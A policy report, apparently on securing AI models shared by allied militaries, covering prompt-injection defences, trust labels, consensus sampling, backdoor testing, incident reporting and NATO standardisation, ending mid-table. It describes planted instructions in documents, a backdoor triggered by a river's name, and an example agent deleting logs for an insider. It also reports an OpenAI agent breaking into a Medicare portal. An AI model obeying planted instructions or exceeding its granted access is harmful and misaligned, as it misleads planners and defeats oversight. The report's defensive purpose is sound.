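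Developers combine some of these measures. Anthropic's coding agent checks incoming text for injected instructions and separately checks each action before taking it, so an attack has to get past both checks. VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment by about 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. The proportional reduction was much smaller against a persistent attacker in the February test of Opus 4.6, where the success rate within 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. B should therefore block a source after a few failed attacks.

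### What five nations advise about agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human intervention. Australia led the work with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks into five categories: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and accountability. The table applies some of its main recommendations to C's assistant.

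| Recommendation | Effect on C's planning assistant |
|---|---|
| Give an agent only the access its task needs, and withdraw it afterwards | It can read bridge reports during one planning task and nothing else |
| Give each agent its own cryptographic identity | B's agent can reject a message from an impostor |
| Have designers or operators decide what needs human approval | The agent cannot treat an order as routine to avoid a check |
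| Require several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and add a person for high-stakes ones | A supply request needs a second agent, a river crossing also needs an officer |
| Deny agents write access to logs | A planted instruction cannot erase its own traces |
| Make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | Conflicting load limits go to an engineer |

The guidance gives an example of why access matters more than good intentions. An agent that installs security updates can write to every file on the company's devices. An insider who is not allowed to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up those logs. The agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it.

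The NSA encourages organisations in the defence sector to adopt these measures. The agencies' recommendation to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks will be much harder for defence users to follow than the rest. Taken literally, it rules out any agent that works on war plans. It does not clearly rule out an assistant that only answers questions, since the agencies distinguish agents from generative AI that produces text for people to use. C's assistant would become an agent once it could send orders or change a plan by itself.

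Armed forces are unlikely to confine agents to formatting reports. But the agencies have good reason to be cautious, because they consider current tests too immature to validate an agent's security reliably. An allied standard that permits agents in planning should state that it departs from this advice and list the extra conditions that justify this.

### Labels that follow a document

Two NATO standardization agreements (STANAGs) could help control what an assistant retrieves. STANAG 4774 sets a common format for confidentiality labels, which record a document's classification and restrictions such as which nations may receive it. STANAG 4778 sets out how to bind a label or other metadata to a document. A digital signature can protect that link, so nobody can swap the label unnoticed. Using the agreements this way is a proposal, since NATO designed neither for language models.

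A label covers a whole document, but the model receives short passages. When a document arrives, B's search software should therefore verify the signature on its label, copy the label to every passage and sign each passage. The filter that checks users' clearances can then work on single passages instead of whole documents.

The answer needs a label too. Suppose C's planner asks a question and the assistant uses three passages. The first may go to A, B and C, the second only to B and C, and the third only to A and C. C is the only nation allowed to see all three, so the answer must stay in C. As with fine-tuned weights, the answer should also take the highest classification of the three passages. This will sometimes be stricter than necessary, because the third passage may not have affected the answer, but software cannot easily tell which passages did.

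Confidentiality labels would not have stopped the planted folder. Its label correctly marks the report as Secret and from A, but does not show that an enemy wrote the words. Allies would have to add a second label for trust, which STANAG 4778 could bind in the same way. Three grades might be enough: text by an identified allied author, outside text that an analyst has confirmed, and everything else.

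Software can then enforce rules based on the trust label. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed a system, FIDES, to stop indirect prompt injection using information-flow control, which sets fixed rules for where data may go. In C's case, the rule could be that once the assistant has read a passage of the lowest grade, it cannot send a message or change a plan without an officer's approval. The software applies the rule even if the model has followed the planted instruction.

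A summary must keep the lowest trust grade of any text it draws on. If ally B's agent summarises a captured enemy folder, the summary should count as enemy text, not as a message from B. Otherwise, untrusted material would be treated as trusted once an ally had summarised it.

These protections depend on honest and careful labelling. A hurried analyst may mark a whole batch of documents as confirmed. Nobody will be able to grade decades of old reports by hand, so unlabelled documents should start at the lowest grade. Even accurate labels do not stop a planner from believing a false load limit in the model's answer.

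### Comparing the answers of several models

For higher-risk uses, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests comparing several models, which can expose a compromised one. Their answers are hard to combine by voting because two models almost never write the same paragraph word for word. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses the models' probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write that answer.

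With five national models, of which the allies assume that at least three are sound, the method works like this:

1. Pick one model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Have all five models compute the probability that they would have written that answer.
3. Divide the average of the three lowest probabilities by the average of all five. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the result.
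4. If the answer fails, start again. After R failed rounds, give no answer.

Two compromised models can assign a harmful answer an arbitrarily high probability, but how often the system outputs it depends on the three lowest probabilities the models assign to it. The compromised models can also assign good answers a probability of zero, which makes the system abstain more often. This wastes time but does not give the planner a false answer.

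Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the three safest models. This holds even if nobody knows which models those are or has defined "unsafe" in advance. The method also limits how much information a compromised model can leak through the wording of its answers. When R is 5, the limit is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits per answer, although leaks can add up over many answers.

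### Five national models, two of them compromised

An officer asks whether a bridge can carry a 60-tonne tank, and the correct answer is no. Three sound models each assign "no" a probability of 98% and "yes" 2%. The two compromised models always answer "yes".

For "yes", the three lowest probabilities are all 2%, so their average is 2%. The average of all five is (3 × 2% + 2 × 100%) ÷ 5, or 41.2%. The method therefore accepts a proposed "yes" about 5% of the time (2 ÷ 41.2). For "no", the three lowest are 0%, 0% and 98%, which average 32.7%. The average of all five is 58.8%, so the method accepts a proposed "no" about 56% of the time.

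In any one round there is a 2% chance that it proposes and accepts "yes", a 32.7% chance that it proposes and accepts "no", and a 65.3% chance that it accepts neither. Allowing more rounds gives these results:

| Maximum rounds (R) | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Guaranteed limit on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% | 2.0% | 65.3% | 2% |
| 5 | 83.0% | 5.1% | 11.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 92.9% | 5.7% | 1.4% | 20% |

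Picking one of the five models at random would give the wrong answer 41.2% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, allies could use a simple majority vote instead of consensus sampling, because it would do nearly as well, with 5.9% wrong answers if the sound models erred independently.

Consensus sampling should work better than voting on longer answers, where voting fails, but it depends on sound models assigning similar probabilities to the same text. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, particularly in long answers. If five models were asked for a two-page plan, the method would almost always return no answer. For now, it is probably best used for short, fixed answers such as a load limit, which an officer or ordinary software can then assemble into a plan.

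The paper's image experiment does not show whether separate models overlap enough, because its two honest sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. A third source hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned one of these pictures for the 30 prompts, and the share of prompts with no answer fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

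The method also needs each model's probabilities, which a supplier selling access over a network may not provide. The question has to go to all five models, and sending it to five capitals would spread C's plans widely, so it would be safer to run all the models at one host.

### When the models fail together

The guarantee offers little protection if the three supposedly sound models share a flaw. If three of the five nations fine-tuned A's base model, for example, a backdoor in that base could affect all three of their models, and the other two could not outweigh them. The allies would have at most three independent models.

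A standard should therefore count models as separate only if they come from different sources. The AI bill of materials already lists the base model and datasets behind each model, so an assessor can treat all versions of one base as a single model. Shared data and suppliers are harder to judge. Two companies may train on many of the same web pages, and one contractor may have written the fine-tuning examples for several nations.

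Allies can directly measure whether two models' errors are independent. If each model gets 2% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about four questions in a test of 10,000. If both are wrong on 50, they are not independent enough to check each other. The test will not find a shared backdoor if its trigger is missing from the questions, so it still matters whether the models were developed from a common one.

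Prompt injection is worse, because all the models may read the same planted page. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

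An attack with an independent 1% chance of beating each of five models would beat three or more about once in 100,000 tries. If it instead had a 1% chance against the strongest model and, when it succeeded, a 50% chance against each of the other four, it would beat at least three in about 0.7% of tries, roughly 700 times as often. Kalai and colleagues likewise expect their method to help more against backdoors than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models.

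Varying the documents helps more here than adding models. B could have one model answer from A's reports and another from C's, so that a single planted folder reaches only one of them. It could also repeat the question with each of the five retrieved passages removed in turn. If the northern route reappears only when the folder is missing, an analyst should read the folder. Sometimes a passage will change the answer because only that passage contains the relevant fact, and a planner should know that too.

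### Which tasks justify the cost

Ten thousand staff who each send 20 requests of 500 tokens a day use 100 million tokens. Sending every request to five models would raise that to 500 million. If B cross-checks only the most important 1% of requests, the total rises by 4%, to 104 million. Consensus sampling takes more computation than a single pass because it may need several rounds, but the difference is small on 1% of requests. Keeping four more models tested, guarded and ready to run costs more than the extra processing, as each may need a rack of expensive chips.

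| Task | Reasonable check |
|---|---|
| Formatting a report or translating a public document | One model, with logs |
| Estimating fuel needs from allied reports | A second model with a different base, and a person if they disagree |
| Choosing a river crossing or a target | At least three unrelated models on short factual questions, different sets of documents, and an officer who sees the original sources |

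Extra models are hard to justify for the first group, but the delay is easy to accept for a river crossing. In the example with five rounds, about one question in eight would go unanswered, and in those cases an engineer could check the bridge before the tanks arrived. An air defence crew with 20 seconds to decide has no such fallback, so it should not depend on a generative model for that decision.

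## Reporting a compromised model and responding together

Some attacks will get past every check, and the ally that notices one may be unable to fix it. If an engineer in nation C spots a false load limit, only B can search the server's logs, and A is best able to test the base model. A standard should assign these tasks in advance, because three governments cannot negotiate them while their staff are still using the model.

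### The order of response

| Step | Who decides | What the standard should fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Whoever sees the problem first | What counts as a reportable event |
| 2. Preserve evidence | B, as host | Which records to copy and how long to keep them |
| 3. Warn allies | The duty officer of the nation that noticed | Contact points, deadlines and a short form |
| 4. Suspend or revoke the version | Each nation for its own staff, two nations together for everyone | How long a suspension lasts and who can make it permanent |
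| 5. Switch to a fallback | The commander whose staff use the model | Which model or manual method replaces it for each task |
| 6. Find affected decisions | B from its logs, then each nation in its own plans | A number on every answer that stays with the text |
| 7. Repair | Whoever signed the faulty part | The evidence that must come with a repair |
| 8. Readmit | Each nation for its own staff | The tests to pass and the tasks to allow first |

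B can destroy evidence by rushing to restart a suspect server. Restarting erases the server's memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. B should instead disconnect the server, leave it switched on and move staff to another one. If the model runs in a confidential virtual machine, B's administrators cannot read the memory, so the software has to save encrypted logs as it runs.

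A compromised version can be suspended temporarily or revoked permanently. In either case, marking it in the register of approved models does not stop copies that are already running, because servers check the register only when they load a model. Withholding the decryption key has the same weakness. A standard should require servers to check every few minutes whether their version has been withdrawn, and to stop answering if it has.

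The allies also have to withdraw the right files. If the flaw is in A's base model, they must withdraw B's fine-tuned version and every other model built on that base. If the flaw is in B's add-on, A's other customers can continue as normal.

An enemy could also abuse the power to suspend a model. Someone who took over a duty officer's account might report a nonexistent backdoor just before an attack and leave the planners without their model. Each nation should be able to immediately stop its own staff from using a model. Suspending it for everyone should require signed orders from officers of two nations, and the suspension should lapse after 72 hours unless they renew it.

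### What counts as a reportable event

Allies could adapt the definitions in a US bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. A subcommittee draft from May 2026 would set up a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, materially degrades a mission, or behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The last category covers near misses. A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness that could, for example, affect a mission or compromise the system's integrity.

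This definition of an incident suits backdoors and prompt injection better than theft, because it concerns what the system does, and a theft does not change that. An allied definition could avoid the problem by listing events:

- Someone without authority has obtained, or may have obtained, weights, add-ons, keys or a large collection of answers.
- A file, program or standing instruction differs from the approved version and nobody can explain why.
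- The model obeyed an instruction planted in a document, or another safeguard stopped it from doing so.
- The model's errors cluster around one name, date or subject.
- An agent went beyond the task or access that staff gave it.

None of these requires anyone to know who was responsible, or whether anyone was.

The draft sorts reports by whether they need a response across the whole department, within one programme or locally. If a report needs a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. An alliance could apply the same rule to any event that affects a model several nations use.

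### Attack, malfunction or bad data

Suppose C's planners ask 50 questions about bridges over one river and get three wrong load limits. If the model normally gets 2% of such questions wrong, they should expect one error, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Three errors therefore look suspicious, but if staff ask 50 questions about each of 1,000 rivers, about 78 rivers will have three or more by chance.

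B can answer part of the question within hours by running a substitution test on an isolated copy of the model. If 60 of 200 answers are wrong with the river's real name and only four of 200 are wrong with a different one, the name is affecting the answers. Other quick tests narrow down the source.

| Test | What it suggests if the error disappears |
|---|---|
| Remove the retrieved documents | One of the documents is false or contains a planted instruction |
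| Run the same files on another server | The first server has a fault, or someone has altered it |
| Remove B's add-on | B's fine-tuning introduced the problem |
| Load the previous approved version | The latest update introduced it |

These tests show where an error comes from but not whether anyone intended it. A false load limit in a report could be an enemy's work or a clerk's typing mistake. If a river's name changes the model's answer, the cause could be a planted trigger or a shortcut the model learned by accident. Investigators may need weeks to tell the difference, and sometimes they never will. The first day's response is the same either way, because staff have to stop relying on the answers and other users of the model need a warning.

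### What late notification costs

An Australian case from 2026 shows how long a warning can take when the organisation that finds a problem investigates before reporting it. The case was civilian, and nobody had stolen or tampered with the model. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament.

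OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it on 19 September. Finding the breach therefore took up to 54 days, reporting it took at least another 29, and the report took nine more to reach senior officials.

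ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The wait seems to have done little damage in Medicare's case. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. A military model can do more harm while its owner investigates. If staff triggered the bridge backdoor 20 times a day, as in the earlier example, a 29-day wait would produce about 580 more wrong answers.

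The government's own handling explains the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. Like OpenAI, the agency investigated before telling others. Staff began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

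An allied standard should require every nation to run a 24-hour duty desk that acknowledges a notice within an hour and forwards it before checking it. A nation that finds a problem cannot assume that the victim already knows. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Australian systems did not detect the intrusion and that the government's inquiry is examining why.

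OpenAI's email was late, but it is a reasonable example of a first report. In it, OpenAI explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password, listed what the agent had read and written, and offered supporting evidence. OpenAI could probably have sent much of this in August with a note that its review was unfinished.

The main argument against early reporting is that it produces false alarms, and officers who receive too many may start ignoring notices. The ally sending a notice should therefore classify the problem as suspected, probable or confirmed. For a suspected problem, allies would only have to search their logs and avoid using the model for high-stakes tasks. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already requires many civil organisations to report in stages, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report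 about a month later.

People also delay reports because they fear blame. The House draft would protect people from retaliation by the Pentagon if they report in good faith. Nations need similar protection, such as a rule that a country cannot lose access to the model solely for making a prompt report.

### Channels that already exist

Allies have several ways to exchange parts of such a report, but none appears to be designed for a military model that several nations share.

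CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which companies and governments plan responses to attacks. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two discussion exercises on AI security incidents, with participants from industry, the US government and other countries. CISA used the lessons in a playbook, published in January 2025, that explains what companies and agencies can tell each other about an AI incident. The playbook can supply a form for sharing this information, but it cannot set a deadline because sharing is voluntary.

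MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, offers a more precise format. Its ATLAS knowledge base catalogues attacks on AI systems, and anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE explains that trusted contributors receive protected, anonymised data in return. According to MITRE (2024), a useful record covers the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. ATLAS builds these records on STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging cyber threat data, so many military security teams could read them with tools they already have. MITRE (2025) planned to cover failures as well as attacks in the following year, which would suit reports whose cause is unknown. MITRE says the ATLAS team also started a NATO exploratory group on threats to AI systems in March 2023. Anonymity makes these records less useful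 in an emergency, because C needs to know that the affected model is B's.

NATO has its own channels for ordinary cyberattacks. NCIA's security teams defend the alliance's networks around the clock, and each nation defends its own. Since 2023, a member under serious attack has been able to ask other allies for experts through a NATO support scheme. In 2024, the allies agreed to create an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium. These bodies could relay a warning about a compromised model over classified links, but NATO does not appear to have published a form or deadline for such warnings.

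The US clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, has a narrower purpose. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) directs the Treasury to work with other agencies and industry volunteers to coordinate scanning for flaws, confirm them and prioritise repairs. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July as Gold Eagle, a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

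Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle could help allies with flaws in the server software around a model, but a backdoor in the weights is a different problem because programmers cannot correct it by rewriting a faulty line of code.

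The Pentagon programme in the House bill would come closest to what allies need, since it covers both incidents and vulnerabilities and provides a way to share logs and model information. The House passed the bill with the programme in it by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 14 July, the Senate had voted against starting debate on its own version. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final text. A senior senator expected it to be settled together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* shows that members were still arguing over the act in early December.

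The programme was therefore not law as of 5 December 2026. Even if Congress passes it, it will bind the Pentagon but not allied governments. Under the May draft, reporting also need only be "prompt", with no deadline in hours.

### What allies can share

B can give useful warnings without sending anyone its model, although each kind of information has its own risk.

| Information | How allies can use it | Why B might hesitate |
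|---|---|---|
| Hash of the affected file | Check whether they hold the same file | It shows which model B uses |
| Trigger | Test their own models and block requests that contain it | It may name a place in a secret plan |
| Detector settings | Repeat B's scan | An enemy could design a backdoor that stays below the alarm level |
| Attack pattern | Search their own logs for similar activity | It may reveal how B caught the attacker |

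Hashes should go out first because they reveal least. If A has given each holder a slightly different copy, it must send the hash of every copy, or an ally will wrongly conclude that its file is safe.

Triggers need more careful handling, because if B tells 20 nations which river's name sets off the backdoor, an insider in one of them could exploit any copy still in service. Sending a hash of the name would not hide it, since an ally could hash a list of river names and find the match. B could instead send a test program that runs inside a protected machine at each ally and reports only whether the model failed. Once every holder has suspended the version, B can share the trigger more widely.

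Nations will usually withhold the model's weights, its training data and the questions their staff have asked it. The questions reveal plans, and the data may include reports that a third country has forbidden the reporting nation to pass on. A government may also hide how it learned of an attack if saying so would expose a spy or an intercepted message. It can still report the affected version and recommend an action, and the form should allow it to leave the source blank.

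Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The law firm Wiley warns in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* that contractors may be reluctant to show the Pentagon unfinished models if they would then have to report vulnerabilities broadly. Allies could reduce that reluctance by limiting who sees reports on models that are not yet in service.

### The first 72 hours

In this version of the bridge example, the faulty add-on has been in use for 40 days.

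| Hour | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer in C sees that the model gives 62 tonnes for a bridge that can bear 50, and saves the answer | The engineer |
| 1 | C warns A and B of a suspected problem and stops its staff using the model for bridges | C's duty officer |
| 2 | B acknowledges the warning, copies its logs and disconnects one server without switching it off | B's duty officer |
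| 4 | B finds that the river's name changes the answer, even without documents | B's testers |
| 5 | B and C suspend the version for everyone, and planners switch to the fallback | Officers of B and C, then commanders |
| 12 | A finds that its base model answers correctly, which points to B's add-on | A's testers |
| 24 | B identifies 800 answers that may be wrong and sends a fuller report | B's duty officer |
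| 38 | Engineers finish checking the answers and correct two plans | Each nation |
| 60 | B's previous add-on passes its tests, including tests with the new trigger | B's testers |
| 72 | B revokes the faulty add-on, and the allies readmit the previous one for low-risk tasks | B as signer, then each nation |

The 800 answers come from 20 a day over 40 days. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each one, the work takes 133 hours, or a little over 13 hours for a team of ten. The engineers should start with answers used in operations already under way, because a column may already be on its way to the bridge.

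B's logs record who received each answer but not what that person did with it. A planner may have typed "62 tonnes" into a plan that a colleague later copied. The standard should therefore require that every answer carry a reference number and that planning software keep this number with the text, so that each nation can search its plans for it. If staff copied the figure by hand, officers will have to ask them where they used it.

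It may be unclear at hour 72 who corrupted the add-on. B still has to search its fine-tuning data for the false orders, and it should not train a new version on that data until it has found them.

The case would be much worse if A's base model had also given the wrong answer at hour 12. A would have to warn every customer, and B's previous add-on would be no help because it runs on the same base. The allies would need an unrelated model, possibly for months.

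### Fallback depends on replaceable models

B can switch to another model within hours only if its planning software already works with that model. Wei and Shu propose converting every model's output into a common format before other software uses it. For bridge questions, that format could be the form in which the reader model fills in a name, load limit and date. They also advise keeping the rules for human approval outside the supplier's model and its hidden instructions, so that the rules still apply after a change of supplier. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test a system built this way.

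Switching models without preparation can be slow. The Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work away from Anthropic six months after their dispute became public. An ally that finds a backdoor in its model may have only hours to switch.

A standard should include three levels of fallback. The previous approved version is the quickest to restore, but it may contain the same flaw. A model built on a different base model is safer but probably less familiar to staff. The last resort is a manual method, such as an engineer using printed load tables, which also works when the power fails. Wei and Shu warn that a system that stops when its model is unavailable may be safe but leaves the mission stranded.

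The spare model will often have less capacity. If staff normally send 200,000 requests a day and the spare model can answer 40,000, four in five requests will have to wait. Commanders should decide before a crisis which tasks come first. B should also send the spare model a small share of ordinary work, because faults can go unnoticed in a model that nobody uses.

Allies do not all need the same fallback. Wei and Shu suggest that allies standardise how their systems record sources, apply restrictions, keep logs and obtain human approval, but let each nation choose its own models. C could then switch to its own model and still send B a plan that B's software can read.

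### What exercises have rehearsed

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Estonia, runs an annual exercise called Crossed Swords. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, the 2026 exercise added a training stream in which participants used OpenAI's Daybreak tools to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations. The organisers emphasised human oversight. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone had to respond to a compromised model, warn other nations or switch to a fallback.

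CISA's two exercises came closer, because participants discussed how governments and companies would share information during an AI security incident. But people in a tabletop exercise talk through a scenario without operating the systems, so they can agree to revoke a model without discovering that one server never checks for revoked versions.

An allied exercise should use real servers and a copy of the model with a harmless backdoor. The organisers would keep this copy off live operations. They could start the exercise on a Friday evening, since a weekend passed before anyone began to validate Medicare's warning. Halfway through, they could cut the link to one headquarters and send a forged suspension notice. Afterwards they should report to all participants how long each duty desk took to respond, when the last server stopped using the bad version, and how many of the planted wrong answers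 staff found in their plans.

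## Turning requirements into an agreed and certified standard

These requirements bind no ally until governments agree on a text. NATO's main instrument is the standardization agreement (STANAG). NATO says its members have agreed hundreds of them, on subjects such as in-flight refuelling. Allies could also sign a smaller agreement, write the rules into contracts or build on a civil standard.

### How a STANAG comes into force

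The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) divides the work into seven phases.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the need | NATO's leaders issue a directive, or any interested party submits a proposal |
| 2. Set the task | A NATO committee consults allies, names a working group and sets the conditions for publication |
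| 3. Draft | The group adopts or writes a standard, and drafts the STANAG that covers it |
| 4. Ratify | Each member replies by a deadline that the committee sets |
| 5. Publish | The Standardization Office issues the STANAG |
| 6. Implement | Members change their rules, contracts and equipment, and report when they have done so |
| 7. Review | The group checks the text at least every five years |

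It helps to start with a directive from allied leaders, because allies cannot reject a need their leaders have already endorsed. The Ankara pledge to adopt powerful AI models might serve as that directive, although it does not mention securing them.

The working group must first look for a suitable outside standard, then for a NATO standard it could modify, then for a civil body willing to develop one jointly. It drafts a new standard only if all three searches fail.

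Members can give six responses to a request for ratification. The last column is an invented result for a model security standard.

| Response | Counts towards publication | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | Yes | 7 |
| The same, with reservations | Yes | 5 |
| Ratifying, with no date for implementation | Yes | 6 |
| The same, with reservations | Yes | 2 |
| Not ratifying | No | 4 |
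| Not participating | No | 8 |

If the committee had required 16 ratifications, this standard would pass with 20, but only 12 members would have given a date, and only seven of those would have accepted the whole text. The process continues despite four refusals but stops if any member formally objects. Once the conditions are met, members have ten working days to break silence before the Standardization Office publishes the text.

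A reservation lists the parts of a standard that a nation will not fully implement. Nation C might refuse to let foreign analysts search its staff's questions, which would weaken only the defence against copying. If nation B refused foreign inspectors, C would lose its main way of checking B's server. NATO's procedure allows both reservations, but allies could still agree that a nation with a reservation on certain core rules may not host a shared model.

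The directive sets no total duration. If allies took three months to confirm the need, a year to draft and six months to ratify, the text would take 21 months to appear, and members would still have to implement it. By comparison, Anthropic released at least five Claude models in under a year to September 2026. A fast-track procedure uses the same phases with shorter deadlines. It requires only that no one objects, and the group must review the result within two years.

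Members face no penalty for ignoring a NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG). GPS Daily's *NATO in push for common military equipment standards* reports that NATO again pledged common rules for artillery, ammunition and aircraft, an issue on its agenda since its founding. NATO's own bodies do not ratify STANAGs but must implement the relevant ones, so a STANAG for AI models could bind the data centres that run Maven even if some members stayed out.

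### NATO's unfinished certification standard

NATO has already tried to write a certification standard for AI. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has a nominee from each member, began the work on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO (2023). The standard was meant to turn NATO's six principles of responsible use into concrete checks, particularly on whether people can control a system, trace its decisions and rely on it.

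Security is not one of the six principles, although NATO's 2021 definition of reliability includes testing an application's security. NATO's terms of reference for the board also call for a process standard, which is used to assess how a team develops and manages a system. Such a standard could require B to have a procedure for checking model files but not specify signatures or hashes. It would apply to NATO's own bodies, and allies could choose whether to use it.

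No finished version appears to be public. The milestones a NATO adviser presented in May 2024 (Nguyen, 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*) do not include one. Two months later, NATO's revised AI strategy still listed standards and assessment templates among the outcomes to reach. It also said NATO needed to better understand which testers and certification bodies existed.

NATO has a responsible AI checklist, but it is not public. A Pentagon official said in late 2024 that the United States had developed it with NATO as a version of the US Responsible AI Toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. The US toolkit is for self-evaluation, as Tradewind AI explains. A careful team can use it to find gaps, but C would get no independent evidence about B's model from it.

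### Comparing the routes

The speeds below are estimates.

| Route | Speed | Reach | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANAG | Around two years, less on the fast track | Up to 32 members, minus those that stay out | A commitment without penalties |
| AUKUS or Five Eyes agreement | Months | Three or five nations | Whatever the signatories accept |
| Shared procurement clauses | Months, starting with the next contract | Suppliers that want the business | Enforceable against companies, not governments |
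| Civil standard with a military annex | Faster drafting, then normal ratification | NATO members, and civilian buyers for the main text | Depends on the contract or STANAG that cites it |
| Condition for joining a NATO network | Months, once members agree on the rules | Every nation that connects | Strong, because NATO can refuse the connection |

A small group would reach agreement quickly. The Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) already share intelligence, and an eight-nation group that includes all five revised its AI supply-chain guidance in under five months. That guidance was advisory, and a binding text would take longer. An agreement among these countries would also leave out France, Germany and Poland, which would be reluctant to adopt rules they had not helped write.

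Contracts are the easiest place to start. A NATO official told UK Defence Journal that the alliance can acquire off-the-shelf products in six to nine months (*NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*). If several defence ministries and NCIA used the same clauses on signatures, evidence and notice of changes, those clauses would apply to suppliers from the next round of purchases. But they would not oblige B's government to guard its own data centre.

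A military annex has a precedent in mobile communications. techUK's *The 18 month train* describes how a NATO project built the first release of STANAG 5665 by "profiling" civil specifications from 3GPP, the body behind mobile phone standards. Profiling means selecting and adapting the parts the military needs. Allies could do the same with EN 304 223, the European AI security standard, and add an annex on captured equipment, disconnected units, classification and the evidence that every user may see. This would save drafting time, but members would still have to ratify the result.

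The fifth route deserves more attention than it gets. NATO's (2026) digital strategy, published in January, is advisory for nations but becomes mandatory when they join federated networks for NATO-led operations. It already calls for secure supply chains and cybersecurity testing, but sets no rules specific to AI models. A nation that declined to ratify a STANAG could still face the same requirements when it asked to connect to these networks.

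Allies should probably use these routes in sequence. Common contract clauses could take effect in 2027 while a working group drafts the annex. NATO could then publish it through a fast-track STANAG and make its core rules a condition for connecting to any network that runs a shared model.

### Who certifies a model, and when to retest it

European law mostly relies on conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal requirements before its maker sells it. NATO relies on security accreditation, in which a designated authority certifies a system before it runs on alliance-controlled infrastructure (Mykolas Romeris University, 2026). Accreditation gives NATO a way to enforce a standard, but it covers a whole system on a particular network. Allies also need the model itself to have a certificate that several accreditation authorities could use.

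Three bodies could divide the work. A laboratory would test the model, a national authority would check the laboratory's work and issue the certificate, and the host's accreditation authority would decide whether the model may run there. For the stricter grades, at least one other nation should test each nation's work. A laboratory from B or C would test A's base model, and one from a fourth ally might examine B's add-on and data centre.

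The laboratory would need the full evidence, including the training records, test questions and results for each group of theft routes. C's staff would need less, and some of the evidence would be secret from them. The public part of the certificate should give the model's root hash, the tests it passed and their dates, the backdoor probability that testers assumed before testing, the permitted uses and an expiry date.

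| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
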